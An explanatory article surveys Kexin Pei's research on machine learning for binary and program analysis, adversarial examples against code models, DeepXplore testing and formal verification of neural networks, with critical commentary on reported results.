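# Kexin Pei on machine learning for software security and AI hacking

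## Who Kexin Pei is and the problem he works on

Kexin Pei is a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who trains machine-learning models to analyse computer programs, mainly to find and repair security flaws. This work bears on AI hacking because defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can patch or exploit it. Pei also worked with Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues on *Language Agents as Hackers* (2023), an early test of whether language models can solve hacking exercises.

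On his web page Pei lists a first degree from Hong Kong Baptist University, a master's from Purdue University and a PhD from Columbia University. Suman Jana and Junfeng Yang advised him at Columbia, and he worked closely there with Baishakhi Ray; all three co-wrote many of his papers. He was an intern at Microsoft Research in 2018 and at Google DeepMind in 2022, where his team built program-analysis tools on large language models. (His talk abstracts from early 2023 still call the second employer Google Brain.)

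The University of Chicago's *Kexin Pei* page dates his professorship from 2024. An advance announcement, *UChicago CS to Welcome Nine New Faculty Members*, gives his start as summer 2024 and describes him as working with Google DeepMind in the meantime. The 2023 hacking paper lists a Chicago address under his name, but a poster by Pei from October 2023 still places him at Columbia. The address on the paper most likely reflects a post he had accepted but not yet taken up.

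Pei also co-authored *SWE-bench* (2023) with Jimenez, Yang and colleagues. This test gives a language model 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects and checks its repairs with the projects' own tests. The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the problems. Scores on a corrected version, SWE-bench Verified, later became standard in AI companies' model announcements. That practice ended in February 2026, when OpenAI advised against using the test in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) because test material had leaked into training data (contamination). On a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*.

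### Program analysis

Program analysis means working out what a program can do. In *Analyzing and Securing Software via Robust and Generalizable Learning*, lecture slides from autumn 2023, Pei gives a typical question: can pointer p be null at line L? A pointer is a variable that holds the address of a place in memory. A null pointer holds no usable address, and a program that tries to follow one will usually crash. The analyst wants an answer that holds for every input the program might receive, including inputs chosen by an attacker to cause trouble.

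There are two broad ways to look for a flaw. Static analysis examines the program without running it. It can in principle consider every route through the code, but it has to infer values without observing them, and it tends to raise false alarms on large programs. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records what actually happens, but only for the inputs somebody tried, so a flaw that needs an unusual input can stay hidden through any number of runs.

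The form of the program also matters. Programmers write source code in a language such as Java or C, with names and comments that help other people follow it. A compiler translates the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor carries out, and usually drops the names, types and comments. Security analysts often have only the binary, because malware authors and most commercial vendors do not publish their source code. The firmware in a home router, its built-in software, may contain pieces from several outside suppliers.

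Binaries are further complicated because the same source code can become many different sequences of instructions. The result depends on the compiler, how much it optimizes for speed, the type of processor, and whether someone has deliberately scrambled the code to hinder analysis. Pei's slides show a small C function that stores the number 22 in a variable and returns it. One compilation turns this into a single instruction, while another might produce two instructions, neither of which resembles the first.

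Traditional tools handle this with rules that experts write by hand, and each new application needs more tuning. Machine learning could avoid this work, since a model can learn its own rules from the large amount of public code. Pei thinks this approach is promising, but he objects to what most such models have learned.

### Models that learn how code looks

He stated the objection in early 2023, in the abstract for a faculty job talk at the University of Chicago, *Robust and Generalizable Learning for Analyzing and Securing Software* (2023). He wrote that recent machine-learning approaches "tend to learn spurious features and overfit to specific tasks". A spurious feature is a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with why that answer is right. The models miss program semantics, which is what the code does when it runs.

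Pei traces the fault to the common practice of training a model for one task on the text of programs, sometimes after converting the text into a tree or a graph. If surface patterns predict the answer well enough, training rewards the model for using them, even if it never learns what the programs do. The model then fails when those patterns change. Pei wants a model's answer to stay the same when a program's text is rewritten without changing its behaviour. He writes this as f(T(P)) = f(P), where P is the program, T is any such rewriting, and f is the model.

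His standard example uses two pairs of instructions for the common x86 family of processors. Both pairs work on EAX, a register (a small storage slot inside the processor). The prefix "0x" marks a number in base 16, so 0x16 is 16 + 6, or 22.

| Instruction | What it does | Value in EAX afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| mov eax,0 | puts 0 in the register | 0 |
| add eax,0x16 | adds 22 | 22 |
| xor eax,eax | compares the register with itself bit by bit and writes 1 wherever the bits differ, which is nowhere | 0 |
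| sub eax,-0x16 | subtracts minus 22 | 22 |

The first two lines and the last two share hardly any text, yet each pair leaves 22 in the register. (The pairs do differ in one small way that Pei leaves out. The subtraction sets the processor's carry flag, a single bit that later instructions may consult, and the addition clears it. They match in the value they compute.)

The same problem arises in practice when a widely used piece of code turns out to have a security hole and an analyst wants to know which devices contain a copy. The copies exist only as binaries built by unknown compilers, so the analyst has to search for functions that behave like the faulty one, even if they look different. A model that relies on appearance will miss a vulnerable copy whose instructions are unfamiliar.

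Pei also shows a chatbot's answers about the two pairs. It correctly explained that the first pair sets EAX to 22. Asked whether the second pair was similar, it said no, saying that those instructions set the register to −22. Pei takes this as a sign that the model does not understand the instructions. The evidence for that is limited, because this is a single exchange with a chatbot he does not name, and the answer correctly treats "sub" as an instruction that changes the register's value. The chatbot went wrong on the double negative. Failing to follow the steps through to their result is a narrower failure than not knowing what the instructions mean, though it is just as damaging to someone searching for vulnerable code.

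Pei explains why text falls short by comparing machine code with ordinary language. A model can learn from sentences such as "banana is a fruit" and "orange is a fruit" that the two words have something in common. Machine code contains no such statements about "mov" or "add", which get their meaning from how they change the machine. The argument is strongest for models trained on code alone, because a general chatbot's training text also includes manuals and tutorials that describe the instructions in plain English.

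### One renamed variable

A second example in Pei's talks concerns source code, where the names are still present and can mislead. Yefet, Alon and Yahav, three researchers at the Technion in Israel, published it in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), and Pei's slides credit them. They tested code2vec, a neural network that predicts a suitable name for a piece of code. When they gave it a short Java routine that sorts a list of numbers, it predicted "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. They then renamed only one variable, from "array" to "ttypes". The routine still sorted numbers, but code2vec now predicted "contains" with a probability of 99.97%.

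Yefet and colleagues found the name "ttypes" by calculation. Training a neural network normally means adjusting its internal weights, step by step, to reduce its error. They held the weights fixed and adjusted the input instead. They picked the wrong answer they wanted, calculated which replacement name would push the network hardest towards it, substituted that name, checked the prediction and repeated the process if necessary. Across the models they attacked, the method produced the chosen wrong answer up to 89% of the time, and some wrong answer up to 94% of the time. It also worked without changing existing names. When they added an unused variable called "upperhexdigits" to the same sorting routine, code2vec predicted "escape" with a probability of 100%.

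So the example shows how badly a model can fail when someone is trying to fool it, but it is much weaker evidence of what an ordinary programmer's renaming would do. The attacker also needs access to the model or a similar one. Some of the defences the three researchers tried sharply reduced the attack's success, while lowering normal accuracy by about 2% in relative terms.

In security, though, someone is normally trying to fool the model. Malware authors want their code to pass as harmless, and a dishonest contributor to a shared project may want a bug to go unnoticed. Yefet and colleagues showed something close to the second case with a network that chooses which variable belongs in a gap in a C# program. After they renamed a variable elsewhere in the program to the meaningless string "scsqbhj", the network filled the gap with the wrong variable. The program still compiled, but it now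 had a bug.

Code2vec was a fairly small model, but later systems with far more training still had the same problem in 2022. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) describes a classifier built on CodeBERT, a larger model with broad prior training on code, that also gave a different answer when one variable's name changed from "buffer" to "queue". The new name was ordinary, and a human reviewer would have had no reason to question it.

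### Neural networks and symbolic methods

In January 2025 Pei summed up his research for the University of Chicago's *Faculty Focus* (2025) as "safe machine learning for safe software". The phrase covers both using models to make software more secure and studying whether the models themselves are trustworthy. His work on trustworthiness goes back to his doctoral years, when he and his colleagues built DeepXplore, a tool for testing neural networks. He said he wants models that make predictions about code that people can interpret, with formal guarantees, meaning mathematical proof that a stated property holds.

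This is hard because the two traditions he draws on, which he calls connectionism and symbolism, have opposite strengths. A connectionist system is a neural network. It learns from examples, copes with messy data and needs no hand-written rules, but it gives its answer as a probability, without proof. Code2vec, for example, gave a higher probability to "contains" than it had given to "sort". A symbolic system applies explicit rules to exact symbols, as most traditional program analysis does. It can justify each step and sometimes prove that a certain error will never occur. But people have to write the rules, and exact reasoning about a large program can take too long to be practical.

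Pei usually joins the two by training a neural network on what programs do when they run. His example in the University of Chicago interview is evidently Trex, a tool that finds binary functions with similar behaviour. He said it beat earlier methods by orders of magnitude in both accuracy and efficiency. The accuracy claim is hard to accept, since the gains on his own slides for the same task are 5.7% and 20.5%.

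Pei trains a model to compare functions because running them all would take too long. Running the two pairs of instructions would show at once that both produce 22, but Pei says running code takes about a second per function, so a search through a million firmware functions would take more than 11 days. Each run also follows only some of the routes through a function, so the search would miss similarities that appear on the others.

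His solution is to run programs in advance, during training, which has two stages common in modern machine learning. In pretraining, the model practises a general task on a large amount of data. It fills in hidden parts of programs and their execution traces, which record the instructions that ran and the values they handled. In fine-tuning, it trains on a smaller set of examples of one job, such as recognising similar functions. Pei compares the trained model to an analyst who has written and watched so much code that they can glance at "xor eax,eax" and know the register now holds zero. He calls this "mental execution". After training, the model can examine a program from its instructions alone, without anyone running it.

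## Learning what code does from how it runs

Trex, the tool that finds binary functions with similar behaviour, is the clearest example of the training. Pei, Xuan and colleagues introduced it in *Trex* (2020) and revised it for a 2022 journal article, *Learning Approximate Execution Semantics from Traces for Binary Function Similarity*. They compiled each of 13 open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL, for four types of processor and at four levels of optimization. They made further versions with an obfuscator, which scrambles code. This gave them 1,472,066 binary functions, many compiled from the same source code.

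### Running functions on their own

A function normally runs only when the rest of the program calls it, and it can be hard to find an input that triggers the call. Trex avoids this problem by running each function alone in an emulator, software that imitates a processor. The emulator fills the registers with random numbers and supplies another random number whenever the function reads from memory. It goes through the instructions in order and records the values they handle. In the 2022 version, the emulator skips every jump and call, so a failed check near the top cannot end the run early. Each function runs three times, with different random numbers each time.

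The resulting traces do not reliably show what the whole function does. The real program might never produce those starting values, and a run that ignores jumps can execute two mutually exclusive branches. Earlier tools compared such traces directly and produced many false positives, because random inputs can send two unrelated functions into similar error-handling code.

Individual instructions still behave normally. Adding 3 to a register makes its value 3 larger, whatever that value was. Trex therefore uses the traces only to train a model, which learns these local effects from a very large number of examples.

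### Filling in the gaps

The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. It receives the instructions and the recorded values side by side, so each register appears next to the number it held just before the instruction ran. A 64-bit register can hold 2^64 different numbers, too many for the model to treat each as a separate word, so Trex splits every number into eight bytes, each with 256 possible values. A small additional network then recombines them.

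Pei's lecture slides illustrate the gap-filling with the instructions "sub ecx,1" and "add ecx,3". The value in the register ECX starts at 2, falls to 1 and then rises to 4.

| Hidden item | What the model can still see | What it must work out |
|---|---|---|
| the word "add" | 1 before the instruction, 4 after it, and the number 3 | 1 ? 3 = 4, so the operation is addition |
| the middle value, 1 | a starting value of 2 and "sub ecx,1" | 2 − 1 = ? |
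| the starting value, 2 | "sub ecx,1" and a result of 1 | ? − 1 = 1 |

The model is thus trained to run instructions forwards and backwards, and to choose an instruction that produces a given effect. A single example may not identify the hidden word. If the numbers were 1, 2 and 3, it could be "add", "or" or "xor", since all three give 3 for the inputs 1 and 2. The model needs examples with many different values to tell these instructions apart.

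Hiding more items at once makes the task harder. In another of Pei's examples, four instructions together calculate (12 − (eax + 3)) − 8. With 3 in EAX, the answer is −2. If the intermediate results are hidden, the model has to combine the effects of several instructions to get −2. Pei gradually raises the share of hidden items during training, so the model learns from simple cases first.

The training error for one hidden position in Trex has two parts:

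error = −log p(code) − α × [log p(byte 1) + … + log p(byte 8)]

Here p is the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, so the error is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows large as p approaches 0. The weight α is 0.125, or one eighth, so the eight bytes of a number together count as much as one piece of code. In a test on 10,000 functions, the model gave correct answers a typical probability of about 0.48, compared with 0.004 for guessing among 256 byte values.

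### Matching functions without running them

During fine-tuning, the model receives pairs of functions with only their instructions and placeholders for the recorded values. It turns each function into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. Trex measures the similarity of two functions by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if both point the same way. For two functions from the same source code, the training error is 1 − cos, so training moves their embeddings closer together. For an unrelated pair, the error is cos − 0.1, or zero if the cosine is below 0.1, so training moves their embeddings apart until the cosine falls to 0.1.

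An analyst can then compute the embedding of every function in a large collection once and store the results. To look for copies of a faulty function, the analyst computes its embedding and retrieves the nearest stored embeddings.

In the hardest test, the two functions in a pair could differ in processor, optimization and obfuscation at the same time. Trex scored 0.957 on AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Random guessing would score 0.5. When the functions differed only in processor, Trex beat SAFE, an earlier neural network trained on code without traces, by 7.3% on average.

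The claimed advantage on obfuscated code needs more care. Pei and colleagues put it at 14.3% "on average" over Asm2Vec, another model that learns from code alone. Their own figures show a gain of that size only when several kinds of obfuscation are combined: Trex then ranked the right function first 93.0% of the time, against 81.4% for Asm2Vec. For the replacement of single arithmetic instructions by equivalent ones, the scores were 96.8% and 96.1%. That is the kind of change in Pei's standard example of two instruction pairs that both produce 22, and a model that had never seen a trace handled it almost as well. (The Asm2Vec figures come from its creators' own paper. The only version that Pei and colleagues could find to test scored far worse.)

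They also measured how much the traces contributed. The AUC fell by 15.7% without any pretraining, and by 7.2% when they kept the pretraining but removed the recorded values. A little over half of the benefit therefore came from pretraining on code as text, the kind of learning Pei had criticised as too shallow. The rest, a substantial gain, came from the traces, but the text of a program evidently carries more information about its behaviour than Pei suggests in his talks.

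Marcelli and colleagues independently compared a range of similarity tools in 2022, and Trex came second at searching for vulnerabilities. The winner must examine functions in pairs and cannot store embeddings in advance, so it is much slower on large collections.

### The firmware search

For a practical test, Pei and colleagues collected the latest firmware for 180 products, mostly wireless routers. They compiled 16 functions with known security flaws, 15 from OpenSSL and one from BusyBox, a set of small utilities common in such devices. For each function, they checked the ten most similar functions in the firmware by hand. They reported confirmed flaws in four products. The 2022 article leaves out two of the flaws, so its counts differ.

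| Product | Found in the 2020 version, out of 16 | Found in the 2022 version, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquiti sunMax | 15 | 14 |
| TP-Link Deco-M4 | 16 | 14 |
| NETGEAR R7000 | 7 | 6 |
| Linksys RE7000 | 14 | 14 |

Pei's slides give the 2020 counts and report that Trex searched 1.4 million functions in 6.3 seconds. That time appears in neither the preprint nor the main text of the journal article. Both give about 1.4 million as the number of functions compiled for training and testing, not the number in firmware. The speed is still plausible, since earlier embedding systems could search a million functions in around 0.1 seconds. According to the slides, the faulty functions were compiled for x86 processors, but in both versions of the paper they were compiled for ARM and MIPS, the processors in the devices.

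All of these flaws were already public, and the libraries' developers had fixed them, but Trex showed that manufacturers were still shipping old copies. The manual check relied partly on version labels inside the firmware, and for these four products the labels alone would have pointed to many of the same flaws. Searching by behaviour is more valuable when such labels are missing, which Pei and colleagues say can happen with other libraries.

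Trex can also miss flaws because its training counts two functions as similar only if they come from the same source code. Two different sorting methods produce the same output from every input, but the fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to match them. If a programmer rewrote a vulnerable function from scratch and repeated the mistake, Trex might well miss the new version.

### Boundaries, types and memory

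Before anyone can compare functions, a tool has to work out where they begin and end. In *XDA*, Pei, Guan and colleagues (2020) trained a model to mark the boundaries of functions and instructions in a binary's raw bytes. The model was trained to restore hidden bytes, without any execution traces. For example, a function that reserves 40 bytes of memory at its start usually releases 40 at its end, so the model can restore one number from the other. For function boundaries, XDA reached an F1 score of 99.0%, against 81.8% for the commercial tool IDA Pro. F1 is high only if a tool finds most of the true boundaries and reports few false ones. For instructions, XDA scored 99.7% and objdump, a simple tool that treats every byte as code, scored 99.6%. Objdump does well because data rarely appears among the instructions, so XDA's advantage is limited to a few difficult places.

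Pei, Guan and colleagues returned to traces in *StateFormer* (2021), which recovers types, the labels that tell a programmer whether a value is a whole number, a character or a pointer, for example. If a program keeps raising a counter by one and uses it to read memory in steps of four bytes, it is probably working through a list of integers. StateFormer takes a sequence of instructions and assigns one of 35 labels to each item in them. Its average F1 score was 77.9%, and it beat Debin, an earlier machine-learning tool, by 14.6% on the types that both handle. Pretraining mattered far more here than in Trex. In one comparison, the score was 71.3% with it and 38.3% without.

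StateFormer was also 98.1 times as fast as Ghidra, a widely used free analysis program, but it ran on a graphics processor and Ghidra did not. On an ordinary processor, it was about 3.5 times as fast, according to the published timings. Bosamiya, Woo and Parno (2025) argue in *TRex* that nobody can fully recover the original types, because compilation destroys them. Their tool, which is unrelated to Trex despite the name, instead constructs types that describe how the binary handles its data, using logical deduction. It improved on Ghidra's output for 123 of 125 binaries.

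*NeuDep* (Pei, Geng and colleagues, 2022) uses a model to estimate the probability that two instructions access the same memory location, given the instructions and the surrounding code. For example, if one instruction writes to the address held in a register and a later one reads from address 3, they are connected only if the register holds 3. Traditional static tools calculate a range of possible addresses for each instruction and report a connection wherever the ranges overlap. On real programs the ranges can grow to cover almost all of memory, which produces many false alarms. NeuDep adds memory addresses to its training data so that the model can learn to tell locations apart. On 41 software projects, it was 1.5 times as precise as the best existing system and 3.5 times as fast.

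### Small numbers and large ones

In his 2023 slides, Pei tested how much these models had learned about arithmetic, using another subtraction followed by an addition. When the register started at 5, the model restored a hidden value correctly with 98% confidence. When he changed the starting value to 67, its best guess was wrong, with only 28% confidence, and he wrote on the slide, "Does not extrapolate well".

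A model that had learned subtraction as a rule would have no trouble with 67. The failure suggests that this one had learned something closer to a large collection of familiar cases. The Trex preprint does show the model correctly restoring a value of nearly 80 million, but the model could have copied most of the digits from the next instruction, where the trace showed the same number plus 7.

The tools are still useful despite this weakness. Matching two functions may require only a rough idea of what each instruction does, and the test results show that a rough idea helps. But the weakness means that a prediction can't be treated as proof. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that Trex's training does not guarantee a full understanding of how programs execute.

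### Statements about every run

A trace records one run of a program, but a security guarantee has to cover every run. *Can Large Language Models Reason about Program Invariants?* (2023), which Pei wrote with four colleagues from his Google internship, is about invariants. These are statements about a program's variables that hold every time execution reaches a given point, in any run, such as "the index is never larger than the length of the list".

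Daikon, an established tool, runs a program repeatedly and records its variables. It tests many possible statements against the records and keeps as invariants those that no run contradicted. Pei and his co-authors used Daikon's output to fine-tune a language model to predict invariants from source code, without running the program. The model did best when it worked through the program in order and wrote down the invariants at each point before going on to the next. Its predictions were then about as good as Daikon's after five runs.

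Five runs is a modest standard. If every test happened to use a list of fewer than ten items, Daikon could report that lists always have fewer than ten items. A model trained on such reports may learn to make similar mistakes. And even a true invariant may be no help in a proof, as this short loop shows:

```
x = 0; y = 0
while x < 10:
    y = y + x; x = x + 1
```

At the start of successive passes, y is 0, 0, 1, 3, 6 and so on, so "y is at least 0" is a true invariant. To prove it, a checker has to show that it holds before the loop starts, and that if it holds at the start of a pass, it also holds at the end. An invariant that meets both conditions is inductive.

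The invariant "y is at least 0" fails the second condition. If x is −5 and y is 0, the invariant holds and the loop may continue, but after one pass y is −5. The real program never reaches those values, but the invariant does not exclude them, and the checker may not assume anything that the invariant leaves out. Adding "x is at least 0" makes the invariant inductive, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is never negative.

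Daikon selects statements that fit the observed runs without checking whether together they are enough to verify the program, so a model can reproduce Daikon's output perfectly and still leave a proof incomplete. Predicting invariants helps people understand a program or spot odd behaviour, but verification also needs the right combination of invariants.

In his 2023 slides, Pei listed generating secure code together with proofs as future work. He and seven co-authors have since worked on the proofs in *ExVerus* (2026), a system for repairing proofs in Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust. When Verus rejects a proof written by a language model, ExVerus uses counterexamples to guide the repair. A counterexample is a specific set of values for which a step of the proof fails, like x = −5 and y = 0 in the loop above. It is more informative than a rejection alone because x can never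 be −5 in that loop, which shows that the proof is missing a statement about x. Verus then checks the new attempt, so a wrong repair wastes time but is not accepted as a proof.

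## Testing neural networks and proving how they behave

Verus catches mistakes in a repaired proof, but no similar tool checks the answers a neural network gives on its own, and the models Pei trained on traces could go wrong on unfamiliar numbers. Since 2017, Pei and his colleagues have worked on three ways to check or ensure that a network behaves as it should. Testing searches for inputs that make the network fail. Verification can prove that no such input exists within a stated range. Designers can also build a network so that certain mistakes are impossible, whatever it learns in training.

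### DeepXplore

A tester needs to know the right answer to each test, so people usually label the inputs by hand. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) avoids the labeling by giving the same input to several networks trained for the same job. If two networks steer a car left and a third steers it right, at least one is probably wrong. Software engineers call this differential testing and had already used it on compilers and PDF viewers.

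The paper also proposed a way to measure how thorough a set of tests is. Programmers often use code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. That tells them little about a neural network, whose behaviour depends on weights it has learned. Ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code for all 15 networks in the study. Neuron coverage counts neurons instead, the small units that each combine several numbers into one:

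neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input) ÷ (all neurons)

The threshold t might be 0. If a picture of a red car activates five neurons out of eight, the coverage is 62.5%. (The formula printed in the paper requires every input to activate the neuron, but the accompanying text makes clear that one is enough.)

DeepXplore starts with an ordinary input x that all the networks place in the same class, such as "car". It picks one network, j, and one neuron, n, that no test has activated so far. Then it alters x to increase this total:

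objective = (sum of Fᵢ(x) over all the other networks i) − λ₁ × Fⱼ(x) + λ₂ × fₙ(x)

Fᵢ(x) is the probability that network i gives to "car", and fₙ(x) is the output of the neuron. Increasing the total keeps the other networks' answer at "car", pushes network j towards a different answer and activates the idle neuron. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims. Like the later attack on code2vec, DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It uses gradient ascent, repeatedly making the small change to x that raises the total fastest.

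The altered inputs also have to be realistic. DeepXplore could brighten or darken a whole picture, or cover parts of it to imitate dirt on a camera lens. With Android malware, it could only add entries to the manifest, the file where an app declares its permissions and components, so that the malware would still work.

| Task | Size of the three networks, in neurons | Disagreements found from 2,000 starting inputs |
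|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 52 to 268 | 827 to 1,968 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 14,888 to 94,059 | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Steering a car from camera pictures | 844 to 1,560 | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 402 to 802 | 789 to 1,253 |
| Detecting Android malware | 102 to 402 | 2,000 for each network |

DeepXplore took about a second on average, running on a laptop, to find each disagreement between networks. One steering network correctly turned left on a bend but turned right into the guard rail when the picture was slightly darker. The Android malware detectors had classified between 93% and 99% of apps correctly in ordinary tests, yet DeepXplore made them disagree on a modified version of every app it started with.

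Pei and colleagues also added 100 of the new inputs to the training data for digits, using a majority vote among the networks to label them. This improved accuracy by 1 to 3% more than adding the same number of random or conventional adversarial images.

A disagreement between networks is good evidence of an error, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because they may all make the same mistake. DeepXplore also needs networks that differ enough to disagree. It found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two digit-recognition networks whose training sets differed by one image out of 60,000.

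### The trouble with neuron coverage

Differential testing works whether or not neuron coverage is a good measure, and the case for neuron coverage is much weaker. Pei and colleagues reported that including coverage in the objective made the generated digits more diverse, but they measured diversity as the average distance between each new image and the image it started from. The experiment allowed only lighting changes, so a higher score mostly means a bigger change in brightness. In one of three runs, the score rose from 237.9 to 283.3, while coverage rose by only about one percentage point and the number of disagreements between the networks fell from 871 to 776.

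Later work was sceptical of neuron coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a limited correlation between coverage and how well a network withstands small changes to its input. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) says that high coverage does not show that a testing method is effective, and cites earlier doubts about whether raising neuron coverage is a worthwhile aim.

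An example in the DeepXplore paper shows how neuron coverage can miss an error. Suppose a network has one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red, and it mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. The error appears only when both neurons are active together. A test set with one red car and one ordinary face would activate each neuron separately, so both would count as covered, but the error would not appear. Full coverage is also easy to reach. Starting from 12 road pictures, DeepXplore activated every neuron it counted in about 12 seconds (it left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate). After that, neuron coverage can't be used to tell a good additional test from a useless one.

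Researchers who still favour coverage have mostly responded with finer measures. One, defined in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes another, based on pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. These measures are harder to satisfy, but a test can still raise the score by producing a new pattern inside the network, whether or not the network's answer is wrong.

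Despite the criticism, *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still presents neuron activity as a way to judge whether tests have covered all possible cases. No practical set of tests can cover every case for a network that processes photographs, because there are too many possible photographs.

### Calculating with ranges

To prove that a network is safe for a whole range of inputs, a verifier has to work out what outputs that range can produce. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, a verifier built on interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 2 and 3, then b − a lies between 1 and 3. The calculated range always contains every possible output, so if the whole range is safe, the network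 is safe for those inputs.

The calculated range can be much too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but plain interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated and gives a range from −1 (0 − 1) to 1 (1 − 0). This happens often in neural networks, because each input feeds many neurons whose outputs later layers recombine. ReluVal therefore keeps symbolic intervals, which are formulas in terms of the original inputs, for as long as it can. This lets it simplify x − x to 0 before substituting any numbers.

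The paper illustrates this with a tiny steering network. Its inputs are the distance x to another aircraft, between 4 and 6, and the angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The aim is to prove that the output never exceeds 20.

| Method | Calculation | Output range | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | (11 to 27) − (5 to 11) | 0 to 22 | no |
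| Plain intervals, with y split at 3 | lower half: (11 to 21) − (5 to 9); upper half: (17 to 27) − (7 to 11) | 2 to 20 | yes |
| Symbolic intervals | (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y | 6 to 16 | yes |

Splitting helps because narrower input ranges leave less room for impossible combinations. ReluVal splits the ranges repeatedly, starting with the input that most affects the output. It also runs the network on the midpoint of each piece and reports that midpoint as a counterexample if the result breaks the rule.

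Symbolic intervals alone are not enough because most of these neurons apply a function called ReLU to their result. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. If a neuron's formula is positive over the whole input range, ReluVal can keep it, and if the formula is always negative, the output is 0. If it could be either, ReluVal replaces the formula with plain numbers, which don't show how the output depends on the inputs.

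### Avoiding aircraft collisions

The main test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden neurons (those between input and output) and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The output of each network is either advice to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or a report that there is no conflict.

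Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex, an earlier verifier based on a logical solver. For one property, ReluVal finished in about four hours, while Reluplex had not finished after five days. They reported that ReluVal was 200 times faster on average, with speed-ups ranging from almost none on one property to 24,580 times on another.

They also compared ReluVal with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong method of searching for adversarial inputs, on 40 cases in which a violation existed. The attack found 24 of the violations from 50 random starting points, and ReluVal found all 40.

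Splitting input ranges works well when there are only five inputs. A digit image has 784 pixels, and halving each pixel's range just once would produce 2^784 pieces. For a digit network with 1,024 hidden neurons, ReluVal still proved that 956 of 1,000 images kept their classification when every pixel could change by one brightness level. With two levels, it proved this for 721.

### Neurify's sloping lines

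Neurify, which Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, handles the uncertain neurons better. Suppose the number z entering a ReLU lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. Neurify places the output between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l)

If l is −2 and u is 6, the slope is 6/8, or 0.75, and the output lies between 0.75z and 0.75z + 1.5.

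| z | ReLU(z) | Neurify's bounds | ReluVal's bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −1.5 to 0 | 0 to 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0 to 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.5 to 6 | 0 to 6 |

The gap between Neurify's bounds is always 1.5, compared with 6 for ReluVal. The bounds still contain z, so later layers can cancel terms, as in x − x. But Neurify's range can extend outside ReluVal's. At z = −2, for example, it includes negative outputs, which a ReLU can never produce.

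If the bounds are still too loose, Neurify splits a neuron instead of an input. It treats z ≤ 0 and z > 0 as separate cases, and the ReLU is exactly linear in each. A standard solver for linear constraints then searches both cases for a violation. If it finds none, the proof is complete. If it finds a possible violation, Neurify runs the real network to check whether it is a false alarm, and if so, splits another neuron. Each split can double the number of cases, so Neurify starts with the neurons that most affect the output.

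It settled all 178 checks on ACAS Xu and was about 20 times as fast as ReluVal on average. The paper gives the speed-up over Reluplex as 5,000 times, calling this an average in one place and a maximum in another. Neither description fits its results, where the speed-ups for individual properties range from about 8 to 148,872 times.

The largest network had 10,276 ReLUs and steered a car from camera pictures. Wang and colleagues used Neurify to check whether small changes to ten pictures could move the steering angle by 30 degrees or more. When every pixel could change by one level, Neurify proved five pictures safe and reached the one-hour limit on each of the others. At two levels it proved one safe and found violations in two, and at ten levels it found violations in all ten. For uniform changes in brightness, it proved all ten safe for shifts of up to ten levels.

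Such a proof is conclusive for the range it covers, but it does not apply to pictures that were not checked. It shows that small changes to a picture won't move the steering angle far, but not that the original angle was right.

### The leading verifiers in 2026

Verification tools now compete every year in VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 separate problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

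The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois. Like Neurify, it combines linear bounds with splitting, but it runs on graphics processors and adjusts its bounds to make the final result as tight as possible. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third.

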